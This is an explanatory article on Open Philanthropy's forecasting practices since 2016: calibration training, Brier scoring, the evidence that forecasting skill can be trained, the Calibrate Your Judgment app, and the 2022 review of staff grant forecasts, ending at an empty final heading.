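# Calibration training and tracked forecasts at Open Philanthropy since 2016

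## What Open Philanthropy set out to do in 2016

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaker that looked for causes where a donor's money would do unusually much good and recommended grants in them. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, to causes ranging from malaria vaccines to farm animal welfare and the risks of advanced AI. In 2016 its staff began to record, as percentages, how likely they thought their grants were to have particular results, so that they could later compare these forecasts with what happened. They also intended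 to train themselves to make better forecasts.

Luke Muehlhauser was mainly responsible for this work. He had arrived in 2015 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, where he was executive director. His staff biography, Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*, lists forecasting among the subjects he went on to cover as a research analyst. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (Muehlhauser, 2016) starts from the fact that grants rest on subjective judgments about how good a body of evidence is, what a grantee is capable of, and what will happen with and without the grant. Events do little to correct such judgments. As Coefficient Giving pointed out when it changed its name, a foundation doesn't go out of business for repeated misjudgments the way a company does. Some of its goals, such as reducing the chance of catastrophe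 from bioterrorism, are also very hard to measure.

### Why put numbers on grants

Muehlhauser's post gave two examples of numbers that Open Philanthropy already used. One was a 20% chance of success for a criminal justice reform campaign. This was very likely the campaign to close Rikers Island, New York City's jail complex, for which Open Philanthropy recommended $900,000 in December 2015. Its write-up of that grant, *JustLeadershipUSA*, gives the same 20% as an "operational estimate" in which staff had little confidence. The campaign's estimated cost-effectiveness depended on this number. Staff estimated that success would mean 5,000 fewer people in jail over ten years, or 50,000 person-years. A 20% chance of that is worth 10,000 person-years, which at an expected cost of $3 million is $300 per person-year of jail avoided. At a 5% chance of success, the cost would have been $1,200 per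 person-year.

The other example was a 10% chance that a certain sort of technology would arrive within 20 years. This was a forecast about transformative AI by Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, who used the term for AI that brings a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. His original estimate, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), was "at least 10%".

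Neither number is easy to check. The outcome of the AI forecast will not be known until 2036. The outcome of the jail forecast will be known sooner, but Rikers closing would not show that 20% was wrong, because events given a 20% chance should happen about one time in five. Only a large set of forecasts, written down before the outcomes are known, can show whether a forecaster's percentages are reliable.

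*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) quotes an internal document in which Muehlhauser gave four reasons for making numerical forecasts about grants. There is some evidence that people who make and check such forecasts become more accurate, which should in theory lead to better grants. Numbers also make communication clearer between the grant investigator (the staff member who researches and recommends a grant) and the people who decide on it, because "seems likely" could mean 55% or 90%. A written forecast preserves what the investigator expected of the grantee, which is easy to forget by the time the results arrive. And where nobody can tell whether a grant caused a success, the funder can at least check whether its predictions came true about as often as it said they would, and hold itself accountable for that.

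Clearer communication and a record of expectations would be useful even if nobody's accuracy ever improved. Forecasts are harder to use for accountability, because a funder could predict very accurately that its grantees will hire two analysts and publish a report without learning whether the report did any good. Muehlhauser recommended checking forecasts because information about impact is often unavailable, and he did not treat forecast accuracy as a measure of impact.

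### How to score a probability

Muehlhauser most wanted staff to practise calibration, the match between how confident a person is in their claims and how often claims made with that confidence come true. A person is well calibrated if the claims they make with 70% confidence come true about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Most people without training are overconfident, so they give probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the outcomes justify. In Muehlhauser's example, claims made with 90% confidence might be true only 70% of the time, and claims made with 75% confidence only 60% of the time.

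Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Forecasts also need resolution, which is how well they separate the events that happen from those that do not. If half of the events in question happen, someone who knows this base rate can answer "50%" every time and be perfectly calibrated without showing which events are more likely. Prieto gives the example of a market where half the stocks rise each month and half fall. A trader who gives every stock a 50% chance of rising is calibrated but earns no money, whereas a trader whose calibrated forecasts gave some stocks a 60% chance would make a good deal of money.

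The Brier score takes account of both. It is the mean squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and yᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better. Suppose the answer to 50 of 100 yes-or-no questions is yes. A forecaster who always says 50% misses by 0.5 every time and scores 0.5² = 0.25. A better informed forecaster says 80% on half of the questions and 20% on the rest, and is on the right side of 50% for 80 of the 100. Those 80 forecasts miss by 0.2, which squares to 0.04, and the other 20 miss by 0.8, which squares to 0.64. This forecaster's score is the average, 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

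The score also splits into parts. With b for the base rate,

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + b(1 − b)

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events assigned those probabilities happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate. The last term depends only on the questions and is 0.25 when the base rate is 50%. A third forecaster, who knows as much as the second but rounds every answer to 100% or 0%, shows how much overconfidence worsens a score.

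| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 80% or 20%, right 80% of the time | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Says 100% or 0%, right 80% of the time | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Calibration training might turn the third forecaster into the second. It would help the first much less, because that forecaster needs to learn more about the questions.

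A Brier score is hard to interpret without the base rate. If 80% of the events happened, somebody who said "80%" to every question would score 0.16 with no resolution, meaning no ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones. The standard example is forecasting the weather in Phoenix, Arizona, in June, where predicting "hot and sunny" every day earns a nearly perfect score and takes no skill.

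The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they believe. This is important for an organisation that wants honest probabilities from its staff. Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. The *Scores FAQ* on Metaculus, a website that collects public forecasts, gives the example of a rule under which the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct outcome, with higher scores better. Somebody who believes in an 80% chance and reports q can then expect a score of 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), which is highest when q is 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, the same person can expect a penalty of 0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q², which is smallest when q is 80%.

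There are two versions of the Brier score. Glenn Brier's 1950 formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so "80% yes" also counts as "20% no" and the error enters twice. Its scores run from 0 to 2, and always saying 50% scores 0.5. The simpler formula above runs from 0 to 1. On yes-or-no questions the older score is always exactly double, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows. Muehlhauser's post, *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, mixes up the two versions in a footnote. It gives the range as 0 to 1, then quotes a passage from *Superforecasting*, by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, in which guessing scores 0.5, a figure from the 0-to-2 scale. This could mislead readers, because a score of 0.2 looks far better than guessing if guessing scores 0.5, but only somewhat better if it scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's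 own published scores use the 0-to-1 scale.

### What Tetlock advised

Open Philanthropy's staff were making forecasts before they made the plan. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, they began to experiment with explicit probabilities in early 2016 to bring out the predictions already behind their decisions. An early forecast accompanied a $500,000 grant in March 2016 to Tetlock, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who had run forecasting tournaments for three decades. His Good Judgment Project had easily beaten the other entrants in a tournament set up by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, and he called its most accurate participants "superforecasters". In the write-up of the grant, *University of Pennsylvania*, the staff attributed their experiment partly to their interest in his subject, though they did not say how much he had influenced it.

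On 8 March 2016, Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and their colleague Helen Toner asked Tetlock how Open Philanthropy could improve its own forecasting. Open Philanthropy's staff notes, *A conversation with Philip Tetlock, March 8, 2016* (2016), describe several techniques that go well beyond calibration practice.

For distant outcomes, Tetlock recommended forecasting near-term indicators ("Bayesian question clusters" in the notes), which are things that would probably happen in the next year or two if the world were heading towards a given scenario. His example was AI that advances fast enough to disrupt labour markets, with indicators such as driverless Ubers by the end of 2017. An indicator is useful to the extent that its probability depends on whether the scenario is under way. Suppose a forecaster gives the scenario a 10% chance, and thinks some AI feat is 60% likely if the scenario is under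 way and 20% likely if it is not. The 10% should rise to 25% if the feat happens and fall to about 5% if it does not. The forecaster gets feedback on a distant outcome within a year or two, but the 60% and the 20% are also judgments, and the result alone cannot show whether they were right.

He also suggested hiring an outside forecaster as a benchmark. If Open Philanthropy's specialists could not beat a smart generalist in their own fields, they would have considerable room to improve. Specialists had usually done better in his workshops with other organisations, so staff could reasonably expect to pass the test. Having both forecasters answer the same questions would also deal with a weakness of raw Brier scores, which depend on the questions' base rate and difficulty.

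Tetlock described the Delphi method for making group judgments. Each member anonymously submits a probability and an explanation, the group reads and discusses them, and everyone then estimates again, for as many rounds as seem useful. Anonymity keeps status and reluctance to voice an unpopular view from distorting the answers, and the estimates typically converge. Tetlock estimated that the method improves accuracy by about 10%.

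He recommended adversarial collaboration for deep disagreements, and had in mind the one over when strong AI will arrive. Each side proposes questions with checkable answers that it expects to predict better than its opponents. To win, a side has to predict the answers to the other side's questions more accurately than the other side does, which makes it hard to win by choosing favorable questions.

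He also advised staff to practise on questions from their own fields that would resolve within six months, including a few that would resolve within one month, so that they could correct their course early. He warned that typical forecasters hardly distinguish between the chance of an event within three months and its chance within twelve. This error is directly relevant to forecasts about what a grantee will do by a certain date.

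### The October 2016 list

By the time Muehlhauser published his post on 25 October, he had also surveyed the research on forecasting. He judged it thin but useful, and thought that organisations which depend on human judgment seldom make a serious effort to improve its accuracy, even though experts know the techniques well. His list of activities for Open Philanthropy and GiveWell had four entries, at different stages:

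1. **A calibration app.** Under way. Open Philanthropy had contracted developers to build a training program for its staff and the public. It had been considering one before the meeting with Tetlock, who encouraged the idea. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) describes how the app awards points.
2. **Prediction markets and tournaments.** Under way. Open Philanthropy encouraged staff to bet on events at PredictIt or to enter the public contests of Good Judgment Open, and some did. Muehlhauser had not yet studied how well prediction markets perform.
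3. **Forecasts about grants.** Recently begun. Both organisations published some of these forecasts, and Open Philanthropy tracked others in private.
4. **Sessions with a forecast facilitator.** Only planned. Somebody experienced would help staff to put probabilities on their own work, which might improve the forecasts about grants.

This list omits question clusters, the outside benchmark, the Delphi method and adversarial collaboration. Most of the listed techniques were ones that a staff member could take up alone with a few hours' work.

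The forecasts about grants were the part that could eventually show whether any of this worked, but Muehlhauser wrote that staff were so far "simply encouraging predictions" and had not put much effort into making sure that anyone could measure them later. The forecast for Tetlock's grant was easier to score than that suggests. It gave a 50% chance that his Alpha Pundit Challenge, a project to turn commentators' vague predictions into numbers, "or something like it", would have converted at least five more of them by 31 December 2016. It had a count and a date, and only "something like it" left room for argument. A forecast in the previous year's Rikers write-up was looser. It gave a 70% chance that the campaign would result in a commitment from New York's leaders to close the jail, along with a plan. To score it, somebody would have to decide whether the campaign had brought about the commitment.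 It also had no deadline, and Prieto later noted that nobody can ever mark a forecast without an end date false, because the event may still happen.

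## The evidence that forecasting skill can be trained

Muehlhauser was enthusiastic about calibration practice partly because of a webinar he had recently attended, run by Hubbard Decision Research, a company that sells calibration training. Two other participants, who seemed new to the idea, were "grossly overconfident" on the first set of questions and perfectly calibrated on the last. He thought people could learn the skill in a few hours and that research broadly supported this. Some of the studies he cited are weaker evidence than that suggests, and later studies have had mixed results.

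### How a calibration exercise works

A trainee decides whether a statement is true, such as "Mars is farther from Earth than Venus is", gives a confidence from 50% to 100%, and then sees the right answer. After many questions, the trainee groups the answers by stated confidence and works out what share of each group was correct. In Muehlhauser's example, somebody discovers that only 65% of their "80%" answers were right. The next time they feel that confident, they should say 65%.

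In the other common format, the trainee gives a range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth. If far fewer than 90% of these ranges contain the answer, the trainee should give wider ones.

The comparison needs many questions. A perfectly calibrated person who gives 20 answers at 80% confidence will get 13 or fewer right about 9% of the time by chance. So a hit rate of 65% on 20 questions is only weak evidence of overconfidence, though on 100 questions it would be strong evidence.

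Hubbard's course also teaches trainees to check how confident they really are by imagining two ways to win $1,000. One bet pays if their answer is right, and the other pays if a spinning wheel stops in a zone that covers, say, 80% of it. Someone who claims 80% confidence but would rather spin the wheel should lower the number until neither bet looks better.

In the classic experiment, from 1980, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers 11 sessions of 200 general knowledge questions and discussed the results with them for five to ten minutes after each one. The volunteers' calibration clearly improved. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) notes that most of the benefit seems to have come from the first session, which is the main reason to think that a few hours might be enough.

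### The evidence behind the post

In a study quoted in the post, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard MBA students for ranges they were 98% sure contained the answer. The students' ranges missed 41% of the time before feedback and 23% after one round of practice. They should have missed 2% of the time, so practice removed a little under half of the excess misses and left the students still overconfident.

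Royal Dutch Shell trained its geologists on files from its own archives. The geologists estimated the chance of oil at each site, and how much a well might produce, and then learned what had happened. Before the training, they found oil less than 20% of the time at sites where they had estimated a 40% chance. Afterwards, when they estimated a 30% chance, the company reportedly struck oil about 30% of the time. These were real forecasts with money at stake, but the accounts that Muehlhauser quotes don't give the number of geologists or wells or describe a comparison group. Studying past cases also teaches geology, not only calibration. A grantmaker that wanted to copy Shell would have its staff practise on old grant files with the outcomes removed, rather than on trivia questions.

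The largest body of data came from the company behind the webinar. Its founder, Doug Hubbard, had trained more than 1,000 people since 2001. He reported that 80% of them were ideally calibrated by the fifth exercise, another 10% improved but fell short of that, and the last 10% did not improve significantly. His standard for ideal calibration allowed for chance variation in short tests. In his later online course, trainees count as probably overconfident if fewer than 14 of their 20 ranges, each given with 90% confidence, contain the answer. Somebody whose ranges contain the answer only 75% of the time would still reach 14 on nearly four tests in five. If Hubbard used a similar threshold for the 80% figure, many of those trainees may have remained overconfident.

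Hubbard also tested calibration training on real forecasts. In 1997 he trained 16 analysts at Giga Information Group, an IT research firm, and asked them to judge 20 predictions about the industry, such as whether Intel would release a certain processor by 1 June. Sixteen of the firm's clients, all chief information officers without the training, judged the same predictions. The analysts were close to perfectly calibrated, while the clients were very overconfident. But as Muehlhauser pointed out, Hubbard did not assign people to the two groups at random. The analysts predicted the industry for a living and may have been better calibrated than the clients to begin with. Everyone also judged the same 20 events, so a few surprises could have changed a whole group's results. Muehlhauser also wrote that he had not seen the details of the study.

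### Better judgment or lower confidence

*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) reports a later, independent test of Hubbard's course, which takes three to four hours. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts answered questions about city populations before and after the course. Their 90% ranges were far too narrow before it and much better afterwards. On true-or-false questions, though, the analysts were already underconfident, and the course made them more so.

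People who have learned to judge their own certainty should lower their confidence where it was too high and raise it where it was too low. The analysts became less confident on both tasks, and those who improved most on one did not tend to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had mainly taught people to lower their confidence. Their study had no control group, but repeating a test doesn't obviously explain why one set of answers improved while the other got worse.

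Lower confidence would still help a typical overconfident beginner but would harm a grant investigator who was already well calibrated, and nobody can tell which an investigator is without first measuring their calibration.

Muehlhauser reported a common hypothesis that calibration training improves calibration while knowledge of a subject improves resolution. He cited an experiment by Stone and Opel that tested this on 84 students who knew little about art. The students looked at 100 slides of artworks, half of them easy and half hard, and gave the probability that each came from the later of two periods. One group then saw graphs of their own calibration and received a few minutes of personal advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities. Another group heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and a control group did an unrelated task. All the students then judged 100 new slides.

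| Group and slides | Correct answers, before → after | Overconfidence in percentage points, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, hard slides | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 |
| Lecture, hard slides | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 |
| Control, hard slides | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 |
| Feedback, easy slides | 73% → 75% | 4 → −2 |
| Lecture, easy slides | 74% → 81% | 4 → 11 |
| Control, easy slides | 75% → 79% | 5 → 2 |

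Feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve resolution. The lecture improved resolution on the hard slides, but the students' confidence rose by about 14 points and their accuracy by 7 on the easy ones. This is a concern for specialists, because a grant investigator who spends months learning about a field may gain confidence faster than knowledge.

The feedback group also ended up slightly underconfident on the easy slides, as one would expect if the advice had mostly lowered everybody's confidence. Its gain was clear only on the measure of overconfidence. On the broader calibration index, it did not improve significantly more than the control group.

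### An hour of training in probability

Muehlhauser found one study "especially compelling", which tested training in forecasting methods rather than calibration practice. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned volunteers in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project to receive training or not. The training, which never took more than an hour, taught people to start from base rates in comparable cases, update on new evidence, average independent estimates, use statistical models where these exist, and watch for common biases. In the first year, a separate group learned to think through scenarios instead, and later versions of the course added some political science.

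The participants then spent about nine months forecasting events that mattered to US intelligence agencies, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Each year had 100 to 150 questions, and participants chose which to answer. The scores below use the older Brier scale from 0 to 2, so halving the scores on yes-or-no questions puts them on the same scale as Open Philanthropy's.

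| Year | Untrained people | Trained people | Untrained Brier score | Trained Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability training | 152 | 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenario training | 152 | 113 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 194 | 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 | 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The study's text swaps the labels of the trained and untrained groups in its year-four results, and Muehlhauser's long quotation accurately copies the passage, including the error. The text gives the trained group an average standardised score of −0.01 and the untrained group −0.08. Lower scores are better, so these figures would mean that training made people worse. The paper's table labels the groups correctly and shows the trained group ahead. The abstract also gives the range of improvements as 6% to 11%, although the second year's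 was 12%.

This is much better evidence than the rest, because the researchers randomised the training and the participants forecast real events over several months. But Chang and colleagues analysed only people who had forecast on more than 30 questions in a year, and training may have affected who stayed that long. Trained forecasters also revised their forecasts more often. In the third year they made 4.3 forecasts per question, against 1.9 for untrained forecasters. The scores averaged accuracy over every day that a question was open, which rewards people who keep their forecasts up to date. More frequent revision seems to explain part of the benefit in some years. An organisation that writes down a forecast once, when it makes a grant, might not get that part of the benefit.

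The study also did not establish which lessons helped. Forecasters who reported using comparison classes, meaning base rates from similar cases, had the best scores, but they chose when to use them, perhaps on questions where good comparisons were easy to find. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that probability training improved both calibration and resolution in the first two years. It was therefore more complete than calibration feedback, which did little for resolution in the art experiment.

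### Muehlhauser's other advice

Several of the post's suggestions need no training course. Muehlhauser advised giving people a reason to be accurate, such as money or the approval of their peers, and thinking of reasons why a first guess might be wrong. In one experiment, the ranges people gave with 80% confidence contained the truth only 30% to 40% of the time, but nearly 60% of the time when they estimated the low and high ends separately. Breaking a hard question into easier ones may also help, as may learning a lot about the subject.

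Another suggestion was to average several people's forecasts and sometimes to "extremize" the average, which means moving it closer to 0% or 100%. If five people each have a different reason to think an event is likely, and each says 70%, someone who knew all five reasons would probably say more than 70%. Extremizing makes less sense when the forecasters have read the same documents, as colleagues assessing the same grant often have.

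Muehlhauser acknowledged that he had only skimmed many of the studies and had chosen what to include partly by intuition. He suspected that a closer look would show some of the studies to be "deeply flawed and unconvincing".

### The Calibrate Your Judgment app

Open Philanthropy hired Spark Wave, a company led by Spencer Greenberg, in mid-2016 to build its training program. The program, *Calibrate Your Judgment*, came out in December 2018 and is free on Greenberg's website Clearer Thinking. Its thousands of questions include trivia, politics, simple arithmetic, and estimating correlations from scatterplots. Users give either an answer with a confidence level or a range, and receive points immediately. They can track their average score over time and see a curve that compares their stated confidence with how often they were right.

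Greenberg explains in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* why the app does not simply use a standard proper scoring rule. Test users expected to gain points for right answers and lose them for wrong ones. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, a relative of the Brier score on which higher is better, somebody who is 70% sure of the wrong answer still gains a little. Greenberg wanted a "Practical" rule that gave zero points for a 50% answer, positive points when the user leaned the right way and negative points otherwise. He adapted the logarithmic score. For a question with two options, a simplified version is

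points = log₂(2p)

where p is the probability that the user gave to the correct answer. An 80% answer then earns 0.68 points if it is right and loses 1.32 if it is wrong. A wrong answer at 99% loses 5.6 points, nearly six times what a right one would earn, so false certainty is expensive. At 100% the loss would be infinite. Greenberg therefore also wanted a limit on the loss, so that one terrible answer could not ruin a user's whole record.

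Users seemed to learn most from ranges, but ranges were harder to score. *Reflections on the Development of "Calibrate Your Judgment"* (Muehlhauser, 2018) called the problem "to some degree unsolved". Greenberg devised two new scoring rules, and was willing to accept less protection against dishonest answers if that made the points easier to understand.

Muehlhauser acknowledged other weaknesses in the app. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Spark Wave had made it a priority, and work often stopped for weeks. Most of the licensed trivia was probably too easy or too hard for most users. In the comments on Hillebrandt (2018), *New web app for calibration training funded by the Open Philanthropy Project*, one early user complained that many questions were too vague to answer sensibly, but still recommended the training. Muehlhauser thought a better app might include questions about current events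 and the future. A later site, *Quantified Intuitions*, offers practice on forecasting questions whose outcomes are already known.

Muir (2019), who introduced the app for Clearer Thinking, suggested that beginners could reduce their initial confidence by 5% to 15%. This advice has the same weakness as Hubbard's course. It will help most beginners, but the app can show users their own errors, which are a better guide than a standard reduction.

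### From trivia to real forecasts

Open Philanthropy needed better forecasts about grants, and people can become well calibrated on trivia without getting better at forecasting grants. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on whether app training carries over to real events. In its tournament, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. Because the training was generic, these results show that the gains carried over to real events.

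Gruetzemacher and colleagues found the effect by comparing trained students with similar students matched to them. This method is less reliable than comparing randomised groups, and they called their result only a "proof of concept". Their abstract mentions "an interactive app" without naming it, so the result should not count as a test of *Calibrate Your Judgment*.

A larger study tested the app's scoring idea more directly and found no benefit. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, who said which of two cities had more inhabitants and how confident they were. People in one group saw their Practical score after every answer and learned after each block of questions whether they had been over- or underconfident overall. A second group learned only which answers were right,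 and a third served as a control. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration, even on more questions of the same type. Martin and Mandel did not test forecasts of future events or the app itself, which has more varied questions and a calibration curve. But if feedback doesn't help people on the task they are practising, there is little reason to expect it to help on others.

Training that worked in earlier experiments usually involved a person who explained the results. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff talked to each volunteer after every session, and Stone and Opel's students had to repeat the advice they had received. The points shown by an app may not work as well as a person's explanation. On this evidence, an hour's course on base rates and updating was probably a better use of staff time than several hours alone with the app, at least for people who were not badly overconfident.

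Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published before-and-after results for its own staff. Muehlhauser's 2016 post describes plans to train them, and his 2018 reflections are about building the software. The app keeps the kind of record needed for such a comparison, but trivia scores would still provide little evidence about how well staff forecast grants. Measuring that would require comparing the grant forecasts of trained and untrained staff, or each person's grant forecasts from before and after the training.

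## How the logged forecasts scored

By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had logged 2,850 forecasts, and enough had come due to test the probabilities they had assigned. The forecasts were fairly well calibrated but did not separate likely events from unlikely ones very well. The scores are harder to interpret because staff chose and graded most of the questions themselves.

### One grant's forecasts

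In April 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $550,000 over two years to a small group that presses food companies to treat chickens better. The write-up, *Compassion in World Farming USA*, records two forecasts. Staff gave the group a 50% chance of persuading at least one major poultry company to adopt a "meaningful" welfare policy for broilers, the chickens raised for meat. They gave it a 75% chance of playing a major role in securing five or more new cage-free pledges, which are company promises to stop using eggs from caged hens.

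According to Prieto, the template for an internal grant write-up includes an optional table for forecasts, with columns for the confidence level, prediction, due date, score and comments. Investigators are advised to scan their write-up for "expectations or worries" they could turn into predictions. Once Open Philanthropy approves the grant, the table's contents go into Salesforce, a commercial database. Investigators later score each forecast as true, false or "not assessed". If the grant comes up for renewal, they usually do this while finding out how the first grant went. Otherwise they do it after the forecasts fall due.

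The broiler forecast probably came true within months. In July 2016 Perdue Farms, one of the three producers the write-up had named as examples, announced a broiler welfare policy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Leah Garces and Dawn Rotheram, November 8, 2016* (2016), Garces, the director of Compassion in World Farming USA, called it the most progressive policy yet from a poultry producer. But Perdue had not given a timetable, and two other animal welfare groups had also been pressing the company. Garces listed the policy first among her group's successes in Animal Charity Evaluators' *Conversation with Leah Garces of Compassion in World Farming USA* (2017). Open Philanthropy's write-up had warned of conflicting reports about the group's role in earlier victories, so an investigator would still have had to decide whether the group "persuaded" Perdue.

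The cage-free forecast is harder to score from public information. In November 2016 Garces described new pledges from the supermarket chain Publix and the caterer Compass Group, but other organisations had also worked on both. Neither forecast had an end date, so an investigator could have marked either one true if it happened but could never have marked it false.

Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in March 2018, with $1.5 million over three years. The investigator, Lewis Bollard, would normally have scored the forecasts then, but Prieto's review gives only totals, so it does not show how he marked them. The cage-free forecast would get a Brier score of 0.06 if it came true and 0.56 if it did not, while the broiler forecast would get 0.25 either way.

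Investigators see their results on a dashboard that groups their forecasts by confidence level and compares each group's average confidence with how often the events happened. Each group has a 90% credible interval, a range that probably contains the investigator's true hit rate. The interval is wide when there are few forecasts. If it includes the stated confidence, there is no strong evidence that the investigator is miscalibrated. Teams focused on a particular cause also have dashboards.

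### What the 2022 review found

On 16 March 2022, 1,345 of the 2,850 forecasts were ready to score. Staff had marked 743 of these true or false and 115 "not assessed", and 487 were overdue. Staff could mark a forecast "not assessed" because it was too vague, because checking it would take too long, because it depended on a condition that was never met, or because the grant never happened. Most of the other forecasts were not yet due, and 57 had no end date.

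The 743 scored forecasts came out as follows. Each range includes its upper limit but not its lower one, so a forecast of exactly 90% is in the 80–90% row.

| Stated probability | True | False | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 | 39 | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 10 | 32 | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 20 | 53 | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 24 | 36 | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 69 | 82 | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 64 | 36 | 100 | 64% |
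| 60–70% | 86 | 44 | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 65 | 29 | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 34 | 7 | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 5 | 3 | 8 | 63% |
| All | 382 | 361 | 743 | 51% |

The mean Brier score was 0.217, and the table shows what contributed most to it. The base rate was 382/743, or 51.4%, so someone who gave every event that probability would have scored 0.514 × 0.486 = 0.250.

Resolution measures how far the rate of events in each row is from that base rate. In the first row, 11.4% of the events happened, which is 40 percentage points below the base rate. Squaring that gap gives 0.160, and multiplying by the row's 44 forecasts gives 7.1. The results for all ten rows add up to 27.3, and dividing by the total of 743 forecasts gives a resolution of 0.037.

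Miscalibration depends on the average probability that staff stated in each row, which the review gives only for the lowest one (6%). Using the midpoint of each range instead gives roughly 0.004. This matches the exact breakdown in Prieto's slides for a workshop that June, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022):

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Perfect calibration would therefore have improved the score only from 0.217 to 0.213. Resolution had far more room to improve, since it was 0.037 and its maximum at this base rate is 0.25. A calibrated forecaster would get the same resolution by answering either 69% or 31% to every question.

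Scores varied widely around the average. According to the slides, half of the forecasts gave at least a 60% chance to what happened, and a quarter gave it at least 75%. About a quarter gave it less than 50%, and so scored worse than a 50% forecast would have. The median score was 0.160, better than the mean, because a few confident mistakes raised the mean.

Muehlhauser's explanation was that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but good resolution requires research into the particular question. Most of the forecasts had taken "seconds or minutes". His explanation fits the art experiment in which feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve resolution. If he was right, investigators would have to spend much more time on each forecast to improve their scores, and Prieto was unsure that this would be worthwhile given their many other duties.

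The choice of questions could also explain the low resolution, since even a skilled forecaster will have low resolution if they answer only hard questions. One commenter on the review suggested that staff might be choosing the questions they were most uncertain about, and Prieto agreed this was possible. About a third of the scored forecasts were between 40% and 60%.

Open Philanthropy's scores are hard to compare with those of other forecasters. Untrained participants in the first year of the Good Judgment Project scored 0.21 on the same scale, and the Metaculus community averaged 0.150. But both groups answered different questions from Open Philanthropy's investigators and could update their forecasts, while the investigators forecast each question only once. In 2016, Tetlock suggested having an outside forecaster answer the same questions, which would have been a fairer test.

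### Overconfidence below 90%

Prieto concluded that Open Philanthropy was "reasonably well-calibrated" except above 90%, and possibly between 70% and 80%. Eight forecasts were above 90%, and five of them came true. If each had a 95% chance of coming true and the events were independent, three or more would fail less than 1% of the time. Some overconfidence is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain. The 90% credible interval for the hit rate runs from about 34% to 83%, and the three failures could easily come from one or two investigators.

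In the comments on the forum version of *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), Charles Dillon objected to the headline conclusion. He pointed out that the forecasts were also too extreme in the 0–10%, 10–20%, 70–80% and 80–90% ranges, with unlikely events happening more often than predicted and likely events less often. Most of these errors were individually small enough to be chance, but together they were decent evidence of general overconfidence.

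Prieto called this a "very good point" and tried three tests:

- He put all the forecasts into two groups, above and below 50%. Both leaned towards overconfidence, but chance could still explain the gaps.
- He calculated Metaculus's overconfidence score, on which values between 0 and 1 indicate overconfidence. The result was 0.175, but he did not know how to put a margin of error on it.
- He fitted a straight line to the ten points of the calibration curve. A slope below 1 suggests overconfidence, because outcomes then change less than the stated probabilities do. The 95% confidence interval for the slope was 0.772 to 0.996. He considered this the strongest evidence of the three.

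The last test gives the row with eight forecasts as much weight as the row with 151. Another commenter, Dan Keys, recommended treating each forecast as a separate data point. A rough version, using the midpoint of each range in place of the exact forecasts, gives a slope of about 0.84 and an interval from 0.69 to just under 1. So Dillon's conclusion doesn't depend on the smallest row. But forecasts about the same grant may succeed or fail together, which would make the true interval wider.

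Dillon was probably right, although the overconfidence was mild. Prieto noted that calibration varied a lot between forecasters, so his general advice to be less bold could harm some of them. He recommended that they look at their own calibration curve or their team's.

### Staff chose and marked their own questions

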